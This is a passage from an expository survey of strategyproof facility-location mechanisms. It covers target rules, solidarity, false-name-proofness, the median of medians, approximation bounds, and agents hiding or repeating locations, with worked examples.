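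If the library is placed at the median of the left ends of the agents' plateaus, an agent whose change in preferences moves it cannot be indifferent between the two locations under both her old and new preferences. If the library moves right, from $x$ to $y$, her left end must have moved from $x$ or further left to $y$ or further right, so she now finds $x$ strictly worse than $y$. If it moves left, the same reasoning shows that she strictly preferred the original location under her old preferences. The median of right ends also has this property.

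A further condition, plateau-invariance, comes from Moulin's 1984 work on majority winners. It applies when an agent's plateau contains the library and is longer than a point. If the library is strictly inside her plateau, it must stay where it is as long as her new plateau still contains it. If it is at one end, it must stay as long as her new plateau has the same end. If she has a single peak at the library both before and after her preferences change, strategyproofness already keeps the library in place. Berga and Moreno proved that every strategyproof, plateau-invariant rule is weakly non-bossy and has a range with no gaps. Weak non-bossiness alone does not rule out gaps. For instance, a rule that lets Dana choose between 1 and 6, with ties going to 1, is weakly non-bossy, but its range has a gap.

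All the rules in this table are strategyproof.

| Rule | Weakly non-bossy | Plateau-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Median of left ends | yes | yes |
| Lower median of all the plateaus' ends | yes | yes |
| 5 if every plateau contains it, otherwise the rightmost left end | yes | no |
| Median of midpoints | no | no |

Suppose the pooled rule places the library strictly inside an agent's plateau. She has one end on each side of it, so it is at the $(n-1)$-th of the other agents' ends. If her new plateau still contains the library, she still has one end at or to the left of it and one at or to the right, so the library does not move. The rule in the third row is not plateau-invariant. When two agents both have the plateau [3, 7], widening the remaining agent's plateau from [3, 4] to [3, 7] moves the library from 3 to 5, although the left end of her plateau stays at 3. She preferred 3 to 5 before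 the change, so the rule remains weakly non-bossy.

### Neighbours who gain or lose together

The conditions so far concern the agent whose preference changes. *Welfare-domination under preference-replacement* (Thomson, 1999) surveys a condition on the other agents. They deserve neither credit nor blame for the change, so either all of them should be at least as well off as before or all should be at most as well off. Klaus and Protopapas call this replacement-dominance. It is restrictive only with three or more agents, since with two there is only one other agent.

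Under the median rule, a change in one agent's preferences can help some of the other agents and hurt others. Suppose three agents on a street from 0 to 12 have peaks at 0, 4 and 10, so the rule puts the library at 4. If the first agent's peak moves from 0 to 12, the library moves to 10. The agent at 4 now has to walk 6 steps, while the agent at 10, who used to walk 6, no longer has to walk at all.

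Suppose one agent's preferences change and the library moves from one position to another, both between the outermost peaks of the others. The leftmost and rightmost of the others then disagree about the move. An efficient rule that avoids such disagreements therefore cannot let an agent move the library if she is between two others both before and after her change. The median rule violates this condition because it places the library at the middle agent's peak.

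Under a target rule, the planner names a target $t$ and builds the library there if $t$ lies between the smallest and largest peaks. Otherwise the library goes to the peak nearest $t$. This rule picks the median of the $n$ peaks and $n-1$ phantoms, all placed at $t$. With three people and $t = 5$, for example, there are two phantoms at 5. The leftmost rule is the case where $t$ is the left end of the street.

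When one agent's preferences change, her neighbours gain or lose together. If their peaks run from $a$ to $b$ and $t$ is in that range, the library is at $t$ whatever she reports. If $t$ is to the left of $a$, her report can only put the library at a point from $t$ to $a$. The others all have peaks at $a$ or further right, so they all want the library as far right in that range as possible.

Thomson proved in 1993 that, with at least three single-peaked agents, target rules are the only efficient rules with this property. Rakesh Vohra extended the result in 1999 to street networks without loops and to symmetric preferences.

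De, Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*, allow each agent either a single peak or a plateau that covers the whole street. They require that no agent or pair of agents can misreport in a way that makes one of them better off and none worse off, and that every position is the outcome for some reports. With three or more agents, the only rules that satisfy both requirements are again target rules, with a default position for when every agent is indifferent.

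Hal shows why. He will report anything that helps a neighbour, so when he is honest, the library must already be at each neighbour's favourite of the positions he could bring about, and his neighbours must agree on which that is. If his neighbours are Ann at 2 and Cleo at 9, the median rule lets him put the library anywhere from 2 to 9, and they disagree about where it should go. De and colleagues also discuss a 2007 result by Sidartha Gordon, who found that solidarity and group strategyproofness are equivalent for a broad class of efficient rules when the number of agents can vary.

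Target rules extend to plateaus of any length. The library goes at the median of $A$, $B$ and the target $t$, where $A$ is the largest left end of any plateau and $B$ is the smallest right end. With a target of 5, Hal's and Iris's plateaus [0, 10] and Jo's plateau [6, 8] give $A = 6$ and $B = 8$, so the library goes to 6, which is best for all three. The rule is strategyproof. If the library is to the left of an agent's plateau, it is at the larger of $B$ and $t$, and $B$ is somebody else's right end. She can lower $B$ but not raise it, so she cannot move the library right. The same argument with left and right swapped covers a library to the right of her plateau.

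When one agent's preferences change, the others still gain or lose together. If the others' plateaus overlap, the change can move the library out of the overlap only on the side of the target $t$, and none of them prefers it further out. If their plateaus have no point in common and $t$ lies between their smallest right end and their largest left end, the library stays at $t$. If $t$ is further left, the library is between $t$ and their smallest right end, and moving it left helps none of them.

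### Newcomers, absentees and false names

Population-monotonicity extends solidarity to arrivals. It requires that when newcomers join, the agents already there all weakly gain or all weakly lose. The median again fails. If two people at 12 join agents at 0, 4 and 10, the library moves from 4 to 10, which benefits the agent at 10 and harms the other two. Ching and Thomson (1993), in *Population-Monotonic Solutions in Public Good Economies with Single-Peaked Preferences*, found that target rules are again the only efficient rules that satisfy the requirement. Under a target rule, a newcomer can only leave the library where it is or move it towards the target and away from everyone already there.

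Population-monotonicity and replacement-dominance have different consequences when the planner may choose a shortlist of sites. Klaus and Protopapas assume that agents judge a shortlist by its best and worst sites. Population-monotonicity then allows a target interval, such as [4, 6], of which the planner keeps the part between the outermost peaks. Replacement-dominance allows only a single target point. To see why it excludes the interval [4, 6], suppose two agents live at 4.5 and 5.5. If a third lives at 0, the shortlist is [4, 5.5], and if she lives at 10, it is [4.5, 6]. Both shortlists include the first two agents' own locations, so these agents differ only in how they rank the worst sites. When the third agent's location changes from 0 to 10, the distance to the worst site rises from 1 to 1.5 for the agent at 4.5 and falls from 1.5 to 1 for the agent at 5.5. Replacement-dominance does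 not allow one of them to lose while the other gains.

Newcomers may also be fictitious. In an online poll, the agent at 10 could send two extra ballots under invented names, both at 10. The median of 0, 4, 10, 10 and 10 is 10, so the library would be built at her location. A rule is false-name-proof if no agent can gain by sending extra ballots, whether or not she also lies in her own.

Todo, Okada and Yokoo, in *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures*, recount the earlier result that target rules are false-name-proof. Suppose an agent lies and adds false ballots. Changing her own ballot to the truth cannot hurt her, because the rule is strategyproof. Withdrawing the false ballots cannot hurt her either, because, by the solidarity just described, newcomers never help anyone already there.

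This protection can increase the total distance people travel, because a target rule ignores how many people want the same location. With a hundred agents at 9, one at 0 and a target of 5, the library goes to 5, and the total distance is 405. Placing it at the median, which is 9, would reduce the total distance to 9. For streets made up of separate sites, Todo and colleagues cite a theorem that any efficient, false-name-proof rule has an equivalent that ignores duplicate ballots and leaves every participant as well off as the original rule does.

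Real agents may also do better by staying away. *Facility Location with Variable and Dynamic Populations* (Wada, Ono and colleagues, 2018) describes a rule for eleven eligible agents. If at least six take part, the library goes to their median. With fewer, the planner uses a target rule with the status quo as its target. Suppose the status quo is 5, and two agents with peaks at 0 and four with peaks at 10 take part. Both middle peaks are at 10, so the library goes there. If one of the agents at 0 stays away, only five take part and the library goes to 5, which is better for her.

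Wada and colleagues found exactly which efficient median rules avoid this. Let $p^n_1 \le \dots \le p^n_{n-1}$ be the phantoms when $n$ agents take part. Nobody gains by staying away if and only if each phantom for $n-1$ agents lies between two neighbouring phantoms for $n$ agents:

$$p^n_m \le p^{n-1}_m \le p^n_{m+1}.$$

In the turnout example, the phantoms for six agents are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and those for five agents are all 5. The condition requires the first phantom for five agents to lie between two phantoms at 0, so it fails. A median rule that uses the same middle position at every turnout satisfies the condition, although agents can manipulate it by using false names. Target rules also satisfy the condition.

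Wada and colleagues also apply target rules to a room where people come and go and the planner resets the temperature each period. Their rule uses the last temperature as the next target, so the setting changes only when everyone present wants it to move in the same direction. Among efficient rules that do not depend on who will come later, it minimizes the sum of all the changes. The median gives a smaller total distance between the setting and what people want.

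## The median of medians when agents have several locations

A planner may want to minimize the total distance from the library to all the agents' locations. If everyone is honest, building at the median of all the reported locations does this, because the total distance is the same as the loss of a single agent who has all the locations. But under this rule, an agent with three or more locations can sometimes gain by lying.

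Procaccia and Tennenholtz give an example. Mia has locations at 0, 1 and 1, and Noah has two locations at 0. The median of the combined list 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 is 0, so the library goes there, and Mia's loss is 2 and Noah's is 0. If Mia reports 1, 1, 1, the list becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and the library moves to 1. Her loss falls from 2 to 1, while the total loss rises from 2 to 3.

Mia's best point is 1, but her location at 0 counts towards building at 0. By misreporting that location, she makes all her locations count towards the outcome she prefers.

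### Why two locations are safe and three are not

Suppose every agent has one or two locations and can misreport their positions but not their number. The planner builds the facility at the lower median of all the reported locations.

If an agent has one location, that is her best point. If she has two, her best points are those two and every point between them. When the library is not at one of her best points, all her locations are on the same side of it. As with the pooled ends of plateaus, only other agents' reports then keep the library from moving towards her, so she cannot gain by lying. Coalitions cannot gain by lying either, for the same reason.

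With at most two locations per agent, the planner therefore gets honest reports and the smallest total distance. An agent with three locations, like Mia, can want the facility moved to one side while one of her locations is on the other side. She can then gain by falsely reporting that location on the side she prefers. An agent with $2k+1$ locations can have as many as $k$ on the side she doesn't prefer.

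### Moving each agent's locations to her median

Dekel et al. (2010) came to this problem from machine learning. Several experts label data, for instance by rating how well web pages answer search queries, and an algorithm fits a function to all the labels. Each expert wants the function to fit her own labels and may misreport some of them to achieve this. If the function must be constant and the algorithm minimizes the sum of absolute errors, fitting it means choosing one point on a line, and each expert's labels are her locations.

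Their rule, which they call "project-and-fit", has two steps:

1. Replace each of an agent's locations with her median. If she has two middle locations, choose between them in a way fixed in advance.
2. Build at the median of the new list.

An agent with $w$ locations contributes $w$ copies of her median. Mia's locations become 1, 1, 1 and Noah's stay at 0, 0, so the library goes to 1, which is where Mia's lie would have put it under the first rule. In Procaccia and Tennenholtz's description, the planner lies optimally on the agents' behalf, so they have no reason to lie themselves.

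The rule is group strategyproof for the same reason that the median of representative points is. If the library is outside an agent's plateau, all her copies are already on the same side of the library as her plateau, so by lying she can only leave it in place or move it further from her plateau.

### The total is at most three times the smallest

Giving agents no reason to lie can increase the total distance, but Dekel et al. proved that the total is never more than three times the smallest possible. Let $T(x)$ be the total distance from $x$ to all $N$ true locations. Let $a$ be the median of medians and $a^*$ a point that minimizes $T$. Suppose $a$ is a distance $d$ to the left of $a^*$.

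Since $a$ is the median of the $N$ copies, at least half of them are at or to the left of $a$. Each of these copies belongs to an agent whose own median is at or to the left of $a$, and at least half of that agent's true locations are at or to the left of her median. So at least a quarter of all true locations are at or to the left of $a$, on the opposite side from the optimum. Let $q$ be the number of these locations, so $q \ge N/4$.

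Moving the library from $a^*$ to $a$ brings these $q$ locations closer by $d$ and takes each of the others at most $d$ further away. Therefore

$$T(a) \le T(a^*) - qd + (N - q)d \le T(a^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}Nd.$$

The $q$ locations are all at least $d$ from $a^*$, so $T(a^*) \ge qd \ge \tfrac{1}{4}Nd$. The extra distance $\tfrac{1}{2}Nd$ is at most $2\,T(a^*)$, so $T(a) \le 3\,T(a^*)$.

Hossain, Micha and Shah (2020) prove a more general version of this count for weighted locations in *The Surprising Power of Hiding Information in Facility Location*. If at least a share $\alpha$ of the locations is at or to the left of the outcome, and at least a share $\alpha$ is at or to its right, the total distance is at most $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the smallest possible total. The median of all locations has $\alpha = 1/2$, so its factor is 1. The median of medians guarantees only $\alpha = 1/4$, which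 is where the factor of 3 comes from.

Dekel et al. extend the result to fitting a line through the origin, where the planner chooses a slope $a$ and the error at a data point $(x, y)$ is $|ax - y|$. This error equals $|x| \cdot |a - y/x|$, so the data point acts like $|x|$ locations at $y/x$. For example, the point (2, 6) acts like two locations at 3.

### How bad it can get

The factor is close to 3 when a bare majority of agents each have a bare majority of their locations at the wrong place. Similarly, in elections by district, a party can win with little more than a quarter of the votes by narrowly winning just over half of the districts.

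Let $m+1$ agents each have $k+1$ locations at 0 and $k$ at 1, and let $m$ other agents each have all $2k+1$ locations at 1. There are $m+1$ medians at 0 and $m$ at 1, so the library goes to 0. The total distance is then the number of locations at 1. If the library were at 1, the total would be the number of locations at 0. The ratio is

$$\frac{(m+1)k + m(2k+1)}{(m+1)(k+1)}.$$

For $m = k = 10$, or 21 agents with 21 locations each, the totals are 320 and 121, and the ratio is about 2.64. The ratio tends to 3 as $m$ and $k$ both grow.

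No other arrangement with the same numbers of agents and locations gives a worse ratio. With $2m+1$ agents, at least $m+1$ medians are at or to the left of the outcome, and each of those agents has at least $k+1$ locations there. Putting this share of the locations into the general formula gives the ratio above. For three agents with three locations each, the total is therefore at most 1.25 times the smallest possible total. For three agents who all have the same odd number of locations, it is always less than twice the smallest.

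The median of medians can do worse when agents have even numbers of locations, because an agent may then have an interval of best points. Suppose one agent has locations 0 and 1, the other has two locations at 1, and the planner uses the left end of each agent's interval. Counting each left end once per location gives 0, 0, 1, 1, and the lower median is 0. The total distance is 3 with the library at 0 and 1 with the library at 1, so the ratio is 3. The median of all four locations is 1, and that rule is truthful here because nobody has more than two locations. Wang and colleagues give a similar case with three agents, at 0 and ½, at 0 and 1, and at ½ and 1. The median of left ends is 0, which is the worst possible position for the third agent, although ½ is a best point for all three.

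The planner can avoid these cases by pooling plateau ends, as in the rule for plateaus described earlier. She replaces half of each agent's locations with copies of the left end of that agent's plateau and the other half with copies of the right end. If an agent has an odd number of locations, all the copies are at the agent's median. An agent with two locations keeps both, so when nobody has more than two, the rule is the median of all locations. The rule stays truthful for the same reason as the earlier one. It also keeps the factor of 3, because an agent with at least one end of her plateau at or to the left of the outcome has at least half of her locations there.

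### One vote per location or one vote per agent

Because the rule counts each agent's median once for each of her locations, an agent with more than half of all the locations decides the outcome alone. The planner could instead count each agent's median only once. Hossain and colleagues study this version for agents who weight their locations by importance, with each agent's weights adding up to 1. The library goes to the median of the agents' weighted medians.

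This rule also has a factor of 3 if the planner wants to minimize the sum of the agents' weighted distances. For the plain total distance, the factor is $2r - 1$, where $r$ is the largest number of locations any agent has. Suppose one agent has $r$ locations, with all her weight on one at 0 and none on the other $r-1$, which are at 1. Another agent has $r$ locations at 1. The representative points are 0 and 1, and the lower median is 0. The total distance is $2r - 1$ from position 0 and only 1 from position 1. Hossain and colleagues show that both factors are essentially the best a truthful rule can guarantee.

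### Why no truthful rule without chance does better

Dekel et al. also proved that no strategyproof deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 3, even for two agents with the same number of locations. Suppose a strategyproof rule guarantees some finite factor, and let Olga and Pete have $2t-1$ locations each.

We first find two points, far apart, such that the rule builds almost on top of one of them when all of Olga's locations are at one and all of Pete's at the other. Olga's point starts one step to the right of Pete's. The outcome is then within half a step of one of the two points or beyond it. Suppose that point is Olga's. We then move all of Pete's locations to the left so that the gap doubles. The new outcome cannot be closer to Pete's old point than the previous outcome was, since otherwise he could have gained by reporting the new point when he lived at the old one. So the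 new outcome is again within half a step of Olga's point or Pete's new point, or beyond one of them. If it is at Pete's end, we next move Olga's locations to the right. Repeating this makes the gap $D$ as large as we like.

The outcome also cannot lie beyond, say, Olga's point. If it did, Pete could report all his locations at Olga's point, and any rule with a finite factor would have to build exactly there, which is closer to him than the original outcome.

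For the second step, say the outcome is within half a step of Olga's point. Leave $t$ of her locations there and move the other $t-1$ to Pete's point. Her point is still her only best one, and she can bring back the previous outcome by reporting all her locations there. An honest report must serve her at least as well, so the library stays within half a step of her point or goes beyond it. But now $3t-2$ of the locations are at Pete's point and only $t$ at hers. The total is at least $(3t-2)(D - \tfrac{1}{2})$, compared with $tD$ at Pete's point. For large $D$, the ratio approaches

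$$\frac{3t-2}{t} = 3 - \frac{2}{t},$$

which tends to 3 as $t$ grows.

The median of medians meets this limit exactly for two agents with the same odd number of locations. With three locations each, for example, its total distance is at most twice the smallest possible, and no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee a lower ratio.

### Picking an agent at random

Procaccia and Tennenholtz achieve an approximation ratio below 3 with a randomized rule. It picks one agent, with probability proportional to her number of locations, and builds the facility at her median. An agent's report matters only if she is picked, and then reporting truthfully puts the facility at one of her best points.

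For two agents with $w$ locations each, the expected total is at most twice the smallest. Let their medians be $\Delta$ apart, and let $E$ be the sum, over all locations outside the medians, of the distance to the nearer median. A location's distances to the two medians add up to $\Delta$ if it lies between them, and to $\Delta$ plus twice its distance to the nearer median if it lies outside. The expected total, which is the average of the totals at the two medians, is therefore $w\Delta + E$. The smallest total occurs somewhere between the medians, since moving outside them helps neither agent. At least $w/2$ locations are at or to the left of the left median and at least $w/2$ are at or to the right of the right one, so the smallest total is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}w\Delta + E$, which is at least half the expected total.

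If the two agents have $w_1$ and $w_2$ locations, the factor is $2 + |w_1 - w_2|/(w_1 + w_2)$. Procaccia and Tennenholtz conjectured that the factor is $3 - 2/n$ for $n$ agents with equal numbers of locations. Lu, Wang and Zhou proved this in *Tighter Bounds for Facility Games* and showed that the general factor is 3 minus twice the share of all locations held by the agent with the fewest.

Nguyen's *On Randomized Strategy-Proof Mechanisms without Payment for Facility Location Games* gives a short proof that the factor is at most 3. Let $O$ be the position with the smallest total distance to the $N$ locations. The rule picks agent $i$, who has $w_i$ locations, with probability $w_i/N$. If it builds at her median $y_i$, each of the $N$ locations is at most $|y_i - O|$ further from the facility than from $O$. The expected total therefore exceeds the smallest total by at most $\sum_i w_i|y_i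 - O|$. Each term is at most agent $i$'s loss at $y_i$ plus her loss at $O$, and her loss at $y_i$ is no larger than at $O$, so the excess is at most twice the smallest total.

The random rule and the median of medians do badly in different cases. Suppose that one agent has $k+1$ locations at 0 and $k$ at 1, and everyone else has all their locations at 1. With at least three agents, the median of medians builds at 1, which is optimal. The random rule occasionally picks the first agent and builds at 0, leaving nearly every location at distance 1. The table gives each rule's expected total distance as a multiple of the smallest possible, for this case and for the earlier one, in which a bare majority of agents have their medians at 0.

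| Agents, and locations per agent | Bare majority at 0: median of medians | Bare majority at 0: random | One agent at 0: median of medians | One agent at 0: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.47 | 1 | 2.27 |
| 21 | 2.64 | 1.86 | 1 | 2.81 |
| 201 | 2.96 | 1.99 | 1 | 2.98 |

With many agents, the random rule's guarantee is barely better than 3. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a planner who builds just one library may get a worse result.

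### How two agents can gain together

The random rule is strategyproof but not group strategyproof. In an example from Procaccia and Tennenholtz, one agent has locations −3, −2 and 1, and the other has −1, 2 and 3. The medians are −2 and 2, and the rule picks each with probability one half. Each agent loses 4 at their own median and 10 at the other's, so their expected loss is 7. If both report all their locations at 0, the library goes to 0 and each loses 6.

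The agents gain because their loss curves bend. The first agent's loss rises by 1 per step between −2 and 1, and by 3 per step after that. Moving the library two steps from her median raises her loss by 2, while a one-half chance of moving it four steps raises it by 3 on average. Two agents with a single location each would not gain in this way, because each agent's loss changes at a constant rate between their locations. The agents must trust each other, though, since either would do better by reporting honestly while the other reports 0.

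Some random rules are group strategyproof. Procaccia and Tennenholtz give one for a planner who wants to minimize the largest distance from the facility to any location, when each agent also cares only about her own largest distance. The rule uses the midpoint between each agent's outermost locations. It places the facility at the leftmost midpoint with probability 1/4, at the rightmost with probability 1/4, and halfway between these two with probability 1/2. The expected largest distance is at most 1.5 times the smallest possible, compared with 2 for the best deterministic strategyproof rule, and no strategyproof random rule has a better guarantee.

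### How much chance could help

The best approximation factor for randomized rules is still unclear when the objective is the total distance. Lu and colleagues start from three cases in which the agents Olga and Pete have three locations each.

| Case | Olga | Pete | Total at $x$, between 0 and 1 | Smallest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | $4 - 2x$ | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
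| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | $2 + 2x$ | 2 |

Suppose first that a truthful rule never builds outside the interval from 0 to 1, and let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be its average positions in the three cases. In case 1, Olga wants the library as far left as possible and can produce case 2 by reporting 0, 0, 0, so $x_1 \le x_2$. In case 3, Pete wants it as far right as possible and can produce case 2 by reporting 1, 1, 1, so $x_2 \le x_3$. The expected totals in cases 1 and 3 therefore add up to $6 - 2x_1 + 2x_3 \ge 6$, so at least one of them is 3 or more, which is at least 1.5 times the smallest possible total.

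With $2k+1$ locations each, the same steps give $(2k+1)/(k+1)$, which tends to 2 as $k$ grows. So no truthful rule that stays between the outermost reports can guarantee a factor better than 2, the factor the random rule guarantees for two agents with equal numbers of locations.

A rule could sometimes build outside that stretch. If it did so in case 2, Olga would gain less from pretending that all her locations are at 0. Lu and colleagues allow for such rules, and the three cases then show only that the factor is at least 1.2. They extended the argument to 1,001 cases with 1,001 locations per agent and solved the resulting linear constraints by computer, which raised the bound to 1.33. They conjectured that the limit of the method is 4/3. For two equal agents, the best possible factor therefore lies between 1.33 and 2, and a rule could get below 2 only by sometimes building where nobody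 wants the library.

*A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games* (Cheng and Zhou, 2015) lists the same bounds. More recent work has mostly changed the planner's goal. Wang and colleagues, for example, add up the agents' satisfaction on their scale from worst position to best, and the median of medians always achieves at least half of the largest possible sum. This factor can't be compared with the factor of 3 because the two measure different things.

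*Distributed Agent-Constrained Truthful Facility Location* (Deligkas, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2026) considers districts of separate people instead of agents with several locations. Each person has one position and her own reasons to lie. Each district proposes the position of one of its members, and the planner builds two facilities at proposed positions. If people want to minimize the sum of their distances to both, the best truthful rule has a factor of $1 + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.41$, and no rule does better even when everyone is honest. The extra distance there comes from how little the planner learns about each district. Under the median of medians, the planner knows every location, and the extra distance comes from the need to keep the reports honest.

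## What changes when agents can hide or repeat locations

The median of medians counts an agent's median once for each of her locations, so the planner has to know how many locations she has. If an agent can change that number in her report, she can change her own weight. Yan and Chen therefore study three kinds of lie:

- **False values.** The agent reports the right number of locations but puts some of them in the wrong place. The rules in the previous section guard against this lie.
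- **Hiding.** The agent leaves out some of her locations.
- **Repetition.** The agent reports some of her locations more than once.

An agent who can hide locations, repeat them and report false ones can send any list she likes. Hiding and repetition are worth studying apart from false reports, because every location the agent sends is then her own, and a planner who checks the locations would find nothing wrong.

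Suppose the planner builds a library at the lower median of all reported locations. Mia has locations at 0, 1 and 1, and Noah has one at 0. If both report truthfully, the reports are 0, 0, 1, 1, so the library goes to 0 and the total distance from Mia's locations to it is 2. If she hides her location at 0, the reports are 0, 1, 1, so the library moves to 1 and her total distance falls to 1. She gets the same result by reporting each of her locations at 1 twice.

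### Repeating a location to gain votes

The median of medians stops Mia, but an agent can still manipulate it by repeating her location, even when everyone has just one. Suppose three agents have locations 0, 10 and 10, so the library goes to 10. If the agent at 0 reports her location three times, the planner counts her median three times. The list becomes 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, and the library moves to 0.

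No agent benefits from hiding locations under this rule. If the library is to the right of an agent's plateau, all her copies are to the library's left. Hiding some of them leaves fewer copies on that side, so the library stays where it is or moves further right.

The remedy is to count each agent's median once, however many locations she reports. The planner then uses only one number from each agent, and the earlier proof for the median holds whatever that number is. No agent can therefore gain by reporting false values, hiding locations or repeating them. Wang and colleagues use this version and break ties by taking the left end. They consider only false values, but their rule also withstands hiding and repetition.

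Hiding all of its locations and not taking part doesn't help an agent either, as long as the planner always uses the lower median. Agents could still manipulate the outcome by voting under invented names, and the planner would need a target rule to prevent that.

Preventing agents from gaining by repeating locations can push the total distance far above the minimum when agents really do have different numbers of locations. Suppose one agent has a single location at 0 and another has one at 1. The library must be at least 1/2 away from one of them, say the agent at 0. Now suppose that this agent has a hundred locations at 0. A truthful rule cannot place the library any closer to her, since otherwise the agent with one location would report it a hundred times. The total distance is then at least 50, although building at 0 would make it 1. The same argument with larger numbers of locations shows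 that no deterministic rule that is truthful against repetition can guarantee a total distance within a factor of 3, or any other fixed factor, of the minimum.

### Hiding from a planner who checks addresses

Hossain and colleagues study hiding locations separately from other lies because planners can often verify the locations people report. A survey may ask residents for proof of address, or a school district for the addresses of its schools. Reporting a false address may amount to fraud, but an omitted one is hard to detect. The idea comes from kidney exchanges, in which hospitals report pairs of patients and willing but incompatible donors, and can hide some pairs to match them internally.

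When each agent has one location and the planner can check addresses, even the mean is safe from manipulation, because an agent who withholds her address moves the mean away from herself. An agent with several locations can gain by hiding one. For example, if a single agent has locations 0, 1 and 10, the mean puts the library at about 3.67, and her total distance to it is about 12.67. If she hides the location at 10, the library moves to 0.5 and her total distance falls to 10.5.

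Hossain and colleagues prove that if the planner asks for both locations and weights and chooses the median of the agents' weighted medians, no agent can gain by reporting false locations, hiding locations or lying about weights. They also show that if agents can hide locations, no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee an approximation factor below 3, even if agents can't misreport in any other way.

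A rule can be safe against agents who report false values for their locations but not against agents who hide locations, even though an agent has infinitely many ways to report false values and only finitely many ways to hide. For example, one rule builds a library at 0 if the number of reported locations equals the number of agents, and at 1 otherwise. False values have no effect because they don't change the number of locations. But suppose one agent has a location at 0 that she cares about and another at 1 that she doesn't, while everyone else has one location. If everyone reports honestly, the rule puts the library at 1. If she hides her location at 1, the library moves to 0. Other rules are safe against hiding but not against false values, so neither kind of safety guarantees the other.

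The table collects the rules so far, for agents who give all their locations equal weight.

| Rule | Truthful against false values | Against hiding | Against repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all reported locations | no | no | no |
| The same, with at most two locations per agent | yes | yes | no |
| Median of medians, one vote per location | yes | yes | no |
| 0 if there is one location per agent, otherwise 1 | yes | no | no |
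| Median of medians, one vote per agent | yes | yes | yes |

### When the planner does not know the weights

The weights on an agent's locations matter a great deal if she can hide some of them. Suppose an agent owns shops at 0, 4 and 10 but makes nearly all her trips to the one at 10. If the planner weights the shops equally, their median is 4. She can hide the shops at 0 and 4, and the planner will then take 10 as her best point.

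Hossain and colleagues prove that if agents report only their locations, or their locations and a ranking by importance, then only constant rules, which ignore all reports, are truthful against hiding. To see why, suppose a rule gives $x$ for one set of reports and $x'$ for another. Suppose also that every agent has a long list containing her locations from both sets, plus two copies of $x$ and one of $x'$.

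Suppose first that the agents with long lists care only about $x'$. Start from the reports that lead to $x'$ and switch the agents to their long lists one at a time. If a switch moved the library, the agent who switched could bring it back to $x'$ by hiding the additions. The library must therefore stay at $x'$ after every switch, including the last, when everyone has sent a long list.

Now suppose instead that each agent puts slightly more than a third of her weight on $x'$ and slightly less than a third on each copy of $x$. She still ranks the locations the same way, with $x'$ on top, so the planner receives identical reports and still builds at $x'$. But her best point is now $x$, because the two copies together have more than half of the weight. Suppose the agents, one at a time, hide every location except those they list in the reports that lead to $x$. No agent may gain by hiding locations,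 so none of these steps can move the library to $x$. But after the last step the planner has exactly the reports that lead to $x$, which is a contradiction.

So the planner has to ask for the weights, although she cannot check the answers. Asking is enough because it lets every agent communicate her best point honestly. If all locations have equal weight, as in Yan and Chen's model, the planner knows the weights without asking.

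### When the planner cannot tell whose locations are whose

An anonymous questionnaire might produce a collection of addresses with no record of which ones came from the same agent, so the planner cannot calculate anyone's median. This is stricter than anonymity, which only hides the agents' names. Yan and Chen prove in their first theorem that only constant rules are truthful under this condition.

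This is easy to prove when there are $N \ge 4$ locations and the planner must allow for any division of them among agents, including one agent owning them all. Suppose that a truthful rule can return two different positions $a$ and $b$ for lists of $N$ locations.

1. If more than half of the locations are at $a$ and the rest are at $b$, the library must go to $a$. All the locations might belong to one agent. Position $a$ would then be her only best point, and she could get it by sending some other list. Likewise, the library must go to $b$ if more than half of the locations are there.
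2. Suppose $N = 2k+1$, with $k+1$ locations at $a$ and $k$ at $b$. By step 1, the library is at $a$. One agent might own all the locations at $b$ and one of those at $a$. Since $k \ge 2$, her only best point is $b$. If she reports all her locations at $b$, there are $k+1$ locations at $b$, and the library moves there.
3. Suppose $N = 2k$, with $k$ locations at each point. The library cannot be at both, so say that it is not at $b$. (If it is at $b$, exchange the names of the two points.) An agent who owns all the locations at $b$ and one at $a$ can again report them all at $b$ and move the library there.

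In both cases someone gains by lying, so the rule can return only one position. With five locations, this is the lie Mia used against Noah's two locations at 0.

The proof leaves out short lists because, with three locations, building at the median of the list is truthful against false values. An agent who owns all three gets her best point. Any other agent owns at most two and so cannot gain by reporting false values, as shown in the previous section.

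Yan and Chen's own proof relies on Moulin's description of the truthful rules for agents with single locations. Massó and Moreno de Barreda found further truthful rules for the case where these agents care only about distance, so the proof has a gap. The argument above closes it because it assumes no particular form for the rule.

The theorem also needs a qualification. If agents can misreport the values of their locations but not the number, the rule must be constant among lists of the same length, but the constant can differ between lengths, as in the example from Hossain and colleagues that builds at 0 or 1. If agents can also hide locations, the constant must be the same for all lengths. Suppose a shorter list puts the library at $d$, and one agent owns every location in a longer list, all at $d$. She could hide enough of them to match the shorter length, and the library would go to $d$,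 so an honest report must put it there too.

### What an agent can reach without changing her median interval

From here on, we assume the planner knows which locations came from the same agent. Every rule that has remained truthful so far uses only the agents' median intervals. A truthful rule can use other information too, since two agents with the same median may rank points on opposite sides of it differently.

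Yan and Chen limit this possibility with a lemma. Fix the other agents' reports and consider all the lists an agent could send that have the same median interval. Then one of two things is true:

- The library is inside the interval for every such list.
- The library is outside the interval for every such list, and it has at most one possible position on each side.

The proof is short. If some lists put the library inside the interval and others put it outside, an agent whose honest list put it outside would send one that put it inside. If two lists put it at different points to the left of the interval, an agent whose honest list gave the farther point would send the other list, because all agents with this interval prefer the closer point. The same is true on the right. If the only possible positions are $s$ on the left and $h$ on the right, the agent must get whichever she prefers.

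Their example of such a rule is a version of the earlier vote between two points, with fixed points 0 and 10. The table shows what happens when an agent has the deciding vote.

| Her locations | Median | Loss at 0 | Loss at 10 | Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 6 | 5 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| 4, 5, 20 | 5 | 29 | 21 | 10 |

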